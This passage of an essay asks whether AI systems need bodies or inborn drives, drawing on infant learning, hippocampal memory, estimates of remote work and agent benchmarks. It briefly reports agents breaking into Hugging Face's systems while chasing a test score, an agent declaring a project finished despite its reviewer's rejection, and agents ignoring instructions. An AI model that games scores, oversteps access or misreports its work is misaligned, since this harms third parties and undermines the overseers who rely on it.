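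One computer model shows how such a signal could help. Marblestone's Asterisk essay describes a 2012 proposal by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman about how infants learn to recognise hands, which vary enormously in shape. Their system began with a crude built-in detector for moments when one thing makes another move. It labelled whatever caused the motion a "hand" and learned from those labels what hands look like, which gave it much of the benefit of having a teacher. Since people usually look at what they are handling, it could then use the hands it recognised to learn to tell where someone was looking.

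This supports Marblestone's claim that inborn signals can make learning more efficient, but not that they matter more than architecture. The variety of cell types below the cortex doesn't settle that either, because it suggests where evolution added detail but not how much that detail speeds up learning. Marblestone calls the idea a hunch. In the same interview, he suggests that any area of the cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model mainly predicts what comes next. He also mentions researchers who hope to make vision systems need less training by building in assumptions about objects, such as that surfaces enclose them. Either flexible prediction or built-in assumptions could explain much of the brain's efficiency without special rewards. He says the questions are "all commingled" because neuroscientists don't know what learning rule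 the brain uses or how its areas connect.

A direct test would keep the network and the data the same and change only the training signals. BabyLM comes closest. Its most successful entries changed either the architecture or the training objective, so both seem to matter. The 2025 winner for language tasks in the 10-million-word division focused training on the words its model predicted least well. This improved the training signal, but the signal is general, unlike an inborn interest in faces. Attempts to copy childhood more closely have been less successful. Arranging the text from easy to hard by hand hasn't consistently helped, and feedback from a larger "teacher" model has so far worked less well than ordinary pretraining. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) concludes that reinforcement learning inspired by child development isn't enough either. These experiments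 all used text, so they can't test signals that help babies choose what to look at.

A learner doesn't need a body to benefit from such signals. Ullman's system learned about hands from video without having any.

### How much the genome can hold

Babies may need less data because evolution has, in effect, already trained them. MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI* quotes Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as saying that AI systems can start out very dumb and become very smart, whereas "Humans are intelligent from the start". On this view, a fair comparison would set pretraining against both childhood and hundreds of millions of years of natural selection.

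But everything evolution learned has to reach the baby through the genome, apart from what the womb and other people supply. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits to store:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 0.78 gigabytes

Patel gave the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which would be right if each letter took a whole byte, but each needs only two bits. A language model with 175 billion parameters needs 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, about 450 times as much as the genome. The cortex has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so the genome has about one bit for every 16,000 of them. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, since people need many of the same genes as yeast to keep their cells working.

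So the genome can't contain the brain's equivalent of a trained model's parameters, but it can contain much useful knowledge, because a short rule can produce a large structure. For example, the rule "connect every cell of this type to the nearest cells of that type" takes few bits and may wire millions of neurons. Many animals can walk within hours of birth, so some rules of this kind must produce working skills.

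Marblestone and Patel think the limit favours inborn training signals, because a reward rule can be very short. Patel compares it to a single line of computer code, and a thousand such lines would take up little space. But a good architecture or learning rule can also be short. Evolution probably supplied some of each, so it mainly explains where a good learner came from rather than competing with the other explanations. Just as engineers didn't have to breed birds to build aircraft, developers don't have to repeat evolution to build a good learner.

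### The hippocampus and the patient H.M.

Adults also learn many things from a single experience, such as where they parked this morning. This kind of learning depends on the hippocampus, a curved structure on the inner side of each temporal lobe.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy whom researchers called H.M. The psychologist Brenda Milner tested him. His IQ was 112, and he remembered his childhood. He could keep a number in mind by repeating it, but he forgot it as soon as something distracted him. He forgot people he had just met and, with few exceptions, learned no new facts for the rest of his life. He could still learn physical skills. Over three days he got much better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each day he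 didn't remember having tried it before.

The operation also removed most of the amygdala and some nearby cortex, so H.M.'s case can't show which loss caused which problem. A later patient, R.B., had damage almost entirely confined to one part of the hippocampus, and his memory problems were similar but milder.

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain needs two learning systems because fast learning damages old knowledge. Each parameter in a neural network helps store many facts, so a network that has learned that birds fly may start to predict that robins can't fly if it then trains only on penguins. AI researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing a few penguins in with many other birds avoids it, but the network then has to learn slowly. On this theory, the hippocampus stores an event at once, using separate groups of neurons so that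 memories don't interfere. Later it replays the event to the cortex many times, in between other memories, and the cortex changes a little each time. This would explain why H.M. kept his old memories, which his cortex had already stored.

Recordings from sleeping rats support the theory. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton found that hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity in which replay happens, and the rats took longer to learn where food was in a maze. This is good evidence that the bursts matter for memory, though it doesn't show that the cortex learns from them.

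The cortex may also need less help from the hippocampus than the theory implies. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampi had been damaged at birth or in childhood. They couldn't reliably remember what had happened that day, but they went to ordinary schools, learned to read and knew roughly as many facts as other people their age.

None of this is evidence that thinking needs drives, because the hippocampus is an older kind of cortex, with fewer layers than the neocortex, and H.M.'s hypothalamus and brainstem were undamaged. His case does count against building an AI system that copies only the neocortex. With his IQ, H.M. could have passed many of an employer's tests, but he could not have kept track of the employer's clients. Engineers can copy the useful functions of the hippocampus without copying its anatomy. DeepMind's 2013 program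 for playing Atari games stored its recent experiences and trained on random samples of them, partly in imitation of hippocampal replay.

### Memory in current AI systems

A language model in ordinary use resembles H.M. in one respect. It can work with what is in front of it, but nothing it reads changes its parameters. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that no current AI system can learn fully continuously. Developers get around this in four main ways:

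| Method | Where new information goes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | The text the model is currently processing | Limited length, and cost rises with length |
| Stored notes | Files the model writes and rereads | The model must write down the right things |
| Retrieval | A searchable collection of documents | The search can miss what matters |
| Weight updates | The model's parameters | New learning can damage old knowledge |

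Some models accept a context of about a million tokens, or 750,000 words. An employee who takes in 2,000 words an hour would reach that amount in 375 hours, a little over nine weeks of full-time work. Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so processing ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Retrieval gets around the limit by putting only relevant passages into the context. A program usually turns each passage into a list of numbers in advance, does the same with the question, and picks the passages whose numbers are most similar. This works well when a document states the relevant fact, such as a client's payment terms, but less well when nobody wrote it down, such as that the client tends to complain in December. The model can record such patterns in notes if it detects them.

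All three of these methods rely on the model's ability to use new information in its context, which can include learning a task from a few examples. But the model acquires this ability slowly, during pretraining. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal mechanisms for it develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than ten times what a person takes in by adulthood.

But a model that rereads its notes doesn't necessarily become more skilled. An experienced auditor recognises a suspicious account without consulting a list of rules. A model probably has to change its weights to build that kind of skill through practice, and changing them can cause catastrophic forgetting. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent when they updated all its parameters. They also tried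 a model with a large bank of memory slots, updating only the slots most relevant to the new facts. It learned the facts equally well, and its score fell by 11 per cent.

In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported a method that uses a model as its own teacher. One copy is given an expert's solution in its context. Another copy tries the task without the solution, and training moves its predictions towards those of the first copy. Like replay, this helps the system retain information that it could otherwise use only temporarily. Because the second copy trains on its own attempts, its parameters are less likely to move far from where they started. The model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones, and it forgot much less than it did with ordinary training on the expert's solutions.

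Learning a few skills in sequence is still much less than learning through years of employment, and the researchers chose what the model should learn. A model that updated itself at work would have to decide which experiences to learn from. It might learn a colleague's mistakes or a fraudster's instructions, and its test results from before release would no longer apply. Notes are easier to correct, because a manager can read them and delete the ones that are wrong.

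## How systems without bodies perform at paid cognitive work

A system without a body can take over only work that people can do through a computer. Economists have estimated how much of this work exists, mostly by asking which jobs people could do from home.

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used US surveys of workers in nearly 1,000 occupations. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, its workers spent most of their time walking or said that handling objects was very important. The remaining occupations made up 37 per cent of US jobs and, because they tend to pay well, 46 per cent of wages. They call this an upper limit, since they excluded only jobs with a clear obstacle to working from home. They classed 98 per cent of the 8.8 million US teachers as able to work from home, and many were teaching online when the paper came out. Without teachers,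 the share of jobs would be about six percentage points lower.

Many jobs mix remote and in-person work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had the language model GPT-4o label every task in the same government database, and found that people could do 34 per cent of them remotely. But the five most important tasks could all be done remotely in only 13 per cent of occupations. Software could therefore do a third of the tasks and still be unable to take over most jobs, because many jobs also require work in person. A surveyor, for example, has to visit the house as well as write the report.

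Counting tasks can also mislead, because some take much longer than others. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, combined surveys of how often workers do each task with a language model's rankings of which tasks take longer. By an earlier measure, language models could help with 44 per cent of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but those tasks take up only about 16 per cent of the therapist's time. Weighting tasks by time lowered the figure for most occupations but raised it for the most exposed ones. It also moved analytical jobs up the ranking and clerical ones down.

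Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) estimate that 40.2 per cent of US labour time is spent on tasks that current AI has the cognitive ability to do. They used three language models to classify the tasks, so the figure depends on how well such models judge what AI can do. These estimates measure slightly different things, but they all suggest that a sufficiently capable system could do a large part of the economy's work without a body.

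### Tests that resemble work

METR measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, using the time a skilled person needs as the yardstick. It gives agents software and research tasks of different lengths, records which ones they complete, and fits a curve:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person takes, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so METR calls *h* the 50 per cent time horizon. The horizon refers to human working time, not the agent's running time, which may be only minutes for an eight-hour task.

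The Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The exact values also depend on statistical assumptions, one of which METR corrected in March 2026, cutting the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

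METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, and a program can usually score the result. A programmer at a company also has to work with old, undocumented code and find out what a colleague really wanted.

OpenAI's GDPval test covers a wider range of work, with tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors, such as writing a legal brief or producing an engineering design. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and other professionals compare the model's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test in September 2025, the best model's work was judged at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 71 per cent for GPT-5.2 that December and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. But each task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can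 find clients, notice that a request is misguided, or deal with the consequences of its work months later.

The Remote Labor Index produced a very different result. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 finished projects from freelancers, including animations, architectural plans and video games, which had taken nearly 30 hours each on average. The two organisations gave AI agents the same instructions and asked whether a reasonable client would accept the work. In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5 per cent of projects. The Washington Post (2026) examined some of the failures, including a data graphic that looked adequate at first but lacked data for some countries and had overlapping text and a legend in the wrong colours.

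The difference between 2.5 and 83 per cent is partly due to timing, since the index result came before several generations of better models. It is also partly due to the work, since freelance projects are longer, many depend on seeing how the result looks, and a single serious flaw can make a whole project unusable. The 2.5 per cent figure is a poor guide to what current systems can do, but the index tests something closer to a complete job than GDPval does.

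FrontierMath Tier 4, by contrast, consists of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, and solving them involves no client. The best model solved about 5 per cent when the tier appeared in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98 per cent for the company's September 2026 model, on a corrected set of 43 problems. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, and someone has already decided it is worth solving. The result is therefore strong evidence that mathematical reasoning doesn't need a body, but weaker evidence that a system without one could run a mathematics department.

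Agents have also completed large software projects. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Over two weeks, at a cost of about $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. The compiler relied on an existing one for a small part of that job, and the programs it produced were slow. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which an agent running the same model built and shipped an iPhone app. Carlini's agents had unusually good feedback, because engineers have spent decades writing tests for compilers and he built a system to run them. By contrast, a company that commissions new software often doesn't know exactly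 what the software should do until people have used it.

### Exploring without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games played on a grid, without instructions. A player has to try actions, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The non-profit ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. The score depends on how many actions a player uses compared with people, so a system that tries actions at random earns little. When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above about 0.5 per cent.

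ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores from September 2026, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. Both are for the same model. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the program that passes information between the model and the game. With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize tried both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through before it acts:

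| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the lowest setting with its memory intact than on the highest setting without it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that the company developed. The model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games when the harness discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from view, and 38.3 per cent when it kept its reasoning and a summary of the history. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

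These results also show why it is unfair to compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, make this comparison although Sol got its score with the Standard harness. ARC Prize uses that harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. For a comparison with people, the higher score seems more appropriate, because human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

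Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels when it ran at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter. The curious agents that played Montezuma's Revenge needed a special bonus and a lot of practice to explore one game. Astra has no inborn curiosity but can explore unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people, so whatever it needs for this must have come from training. Developers may have trained it on similar puzzles, which would make the games more familiar than they look. ARC Prize also stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. Players know that a game can be won, but a new manager's department may not have a sensible goal.

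### Sustained work without human help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By the company's own measurements, agents' success rates rose between January and July 2026. But over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions may have happened because researchers changed their minds, not because the agent needed help.

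Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a longer job, which was to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. Each of two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of a different unpublished paper on AI, six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and rented processors for experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. One declared the project complete seven hours before its deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again.

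This looks like a lack of drive. Habib's patients also stopped as soon as nobody was encouraging them, and in another research test that Kirgis and colleagues cite, people had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a program that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with resources left. That agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, and its paper had most of the same faults. Ordinary software can evidently keep an agent working, but the project also needed something that the software didn't supply.

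Memory explains some of these failures better. The agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, but later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of instructions when the software condensed their history. Training data may explain the poor use of time. Models learn how long work takes from people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, so an agent may underestimate how much it can still do in the time left.

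Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same model several long projects with and without the restarting program, and with and without a memory that always keeps the instructions and budget in view. They could also test a version trained with something like a drive, such as an internal variable that worsens when work stalls. If the restarting program and better memory together did as well as the drive, there would be little reason to think a drive was missing.

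### Choosing worthwhile problems

In every test described so far, people chose the problem for the system, or at least built a game with a goal in it. OpenAI says that people also set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. According to Fortune (2026), the company hopes to build an automated researcher by March 2028 that would set its own research questions.

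Agents rarely choose problems, but this is not evidence that they would choose badly. A laboratory has good reasons to keep control of its priorities even if its agents have excellent taste. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment started with hypotheses that both sets of human authors found reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. That is a good sign, although finding ways to answer a question is easier than choosing the question.

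Missing drives are a more plausible explanation here than they are for persistence. People choose problems partly because something puzzles or annoys them, or because they want a rival's respect. Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that a system can't work out what matters from facts about the world without some source of reward. His example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by reinforcement learning. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever.

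A language model has had rewards in training, and it has read what thousands of scientists thought was worth doing. It mostly lacks feedback on which questions were worth pursuing, since the value of research can take years to become clear and published papers seldom mention the questions their authors considered and dropped. A person learns from a handful of such outcomes over a career, with help from supervisors who have seen more.

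Researchers could use old research proposals to compare the two explanations. They could train one copy of a model on proposals and their outcomes, and train another the same way but with an added reward for discovering things it couldn't predict. Both copies and a group of experienced scientists who didn't know the results would then choose among later proposals that neither copy had seen. If the first copy chose as well as the scientists, feedback would be enough. If only the second did, something like curiosity would look more important.

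### Research judgement

The human authors rejected both papers the Opus agents produced. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results.

The agents gave up on good ideas too early and stuck with bad ones for too long. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other was trying to detect when new data differ from the data a model had trained on. After small tests, it rejected six approaches within the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the signals it was looking for didn't exist, which the author who reviewed it called "a huge leap".

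AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same weaknesses, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they gave fatal problems about as much weight as minor ones. Elliot, the patient who could list his options but couldn't tell which mattered, had a similar difficulty. If Damasio is right about somatic markers, a researcher's sinking feeling about a dataset may help them judge how serious a problem is.

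Still, this is at most an argument for a better value function, which doesn't need a body. Developers mostly train agents on tasks whose answers a program can check, where abandoning a project and starting again rarely helps, so the agents get little feedback on when to give up. Poor memory seems to be a less important cause. A software fault made one agent restart 14 times and the other five times, each time with only its files and a short summary, but their papers failed in much the same way.

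A simple experiment could show which part of judgement an agent lacks. An experienced researcher would watch the agent work and say only "start over" when an approach had become hopeless, without suggesting another. If the agent's papers became much better, it must have had usable ideas but no sense of when to drop the current one. Researchers could then try replacing the human with a value function trained on records of past projects. If that worked as well, bodily feeling would be unnecessary, at least for this purpose.

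The original experiment also needs repeating. It covered only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways to answer the questions. Some members of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The original authors had spent months on their answers, and nobody asked human researchers to answer the same questions in six days. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed instead. Newer models, including Astra, might do better.

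### Reliability

A 50 per cent chance of success is a useful way to measure progress, but no one would employ an accountant whose books were right half the time. METR's formula shows how much difference the standard makes. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and β is 0.6. These are the longest tasks it could complete at each success rate:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
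| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 99% | about 5 minutes |

The last figure extrapolates the curve well beyond what METR can measure, and a real model may fail for reasons unrelated to task length. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would require their success rates on the same tasks. But the calculation shows how a system can do very well on long tasks and still need someone to check its work on short ones.

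Iacoboni blames overconfident errors on a lack of internal consequences. Some of the failures in the Remote Labor Index may have a simpler explanation. Overlapping text is obvious to anyone who looks at the finished page, so an agent that produces it may not have looked, or may not see well enough to notice. More feedback during the task would help even if the agent had nothing at stake.

Motivation can also make an agent less reliable. OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 after its agents, while taking a test of hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. They were persistent, but an employer would have wanted them to care less about the score or more about the rules.

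Researchers could test Iacoboni's idea by training three copies of a model on the same office tasks. One would receive ordinary rewards, one would lose points for confident mistakes, and one would have a lasting internal state that worsened with each mistake. All three would then do unfamiliar kinds of work, with and without a tool for inspecting the finished product. The case for internal embodiment would be strong if the third copy made fewer serious errors than the second even when both could inspect their work.

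### A company with no human help

Byrnes thinks that enthusiasts for language models overlook something when they ask what else could be left once a model has passed an exam with questions beyond PhD level. His example is writing a business plan, founding a company and building it up over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human intervention. He says today's models fall "wildly, comically short" of this. If people were like these models, he adds, we could do small parts of running a business, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and keep the project on track.

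The gap has been closing quickly. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that the time horizon was doubling about every four months. METR reported a time horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take about seven more doublings, which is a little over two years at that rate. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, which included tests of planning towards an unstated goal, rose from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in six months, partly because of better memory.

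These gains make it risky to treat any current failure as permanent, but they don't refute Byrnes. Nobody has measured a time horizon as long as a year, and the trend may not continue for tasks where success is hard to define. Few people could build the company he describes, so a system that can't build it could still match a competent employee. His example is useful because it involves work where nobody assigns the next task.

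Byrnes himself doesn't blame the gap on the lack of a body. He points to Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed Irish poet and novelist who had quadriplegia all his life. If some aspect of having a body did matter, Byrnes expects developers could simulate it, including the hormones. He thinks the problem is that language models get most of their abilities by imitating people and, unlike human societies, can't work things out far beyond what people have already written. Astra's results in mathematics count somewhat against this, though mathematicians had written a great deal for it to build on.

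Any abilities that systems without bodies lack would be easier to see in the running of a small business. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, and Claude sold some items below cost and let staff talk it into discounts. By December, newer models with better tools for tracking customers and stock were mostly making a profit, although people could still persuade them to make bad deals. Anthropic had changed the models and the tools together, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but it hadn't added a body or a drive such as hunger.
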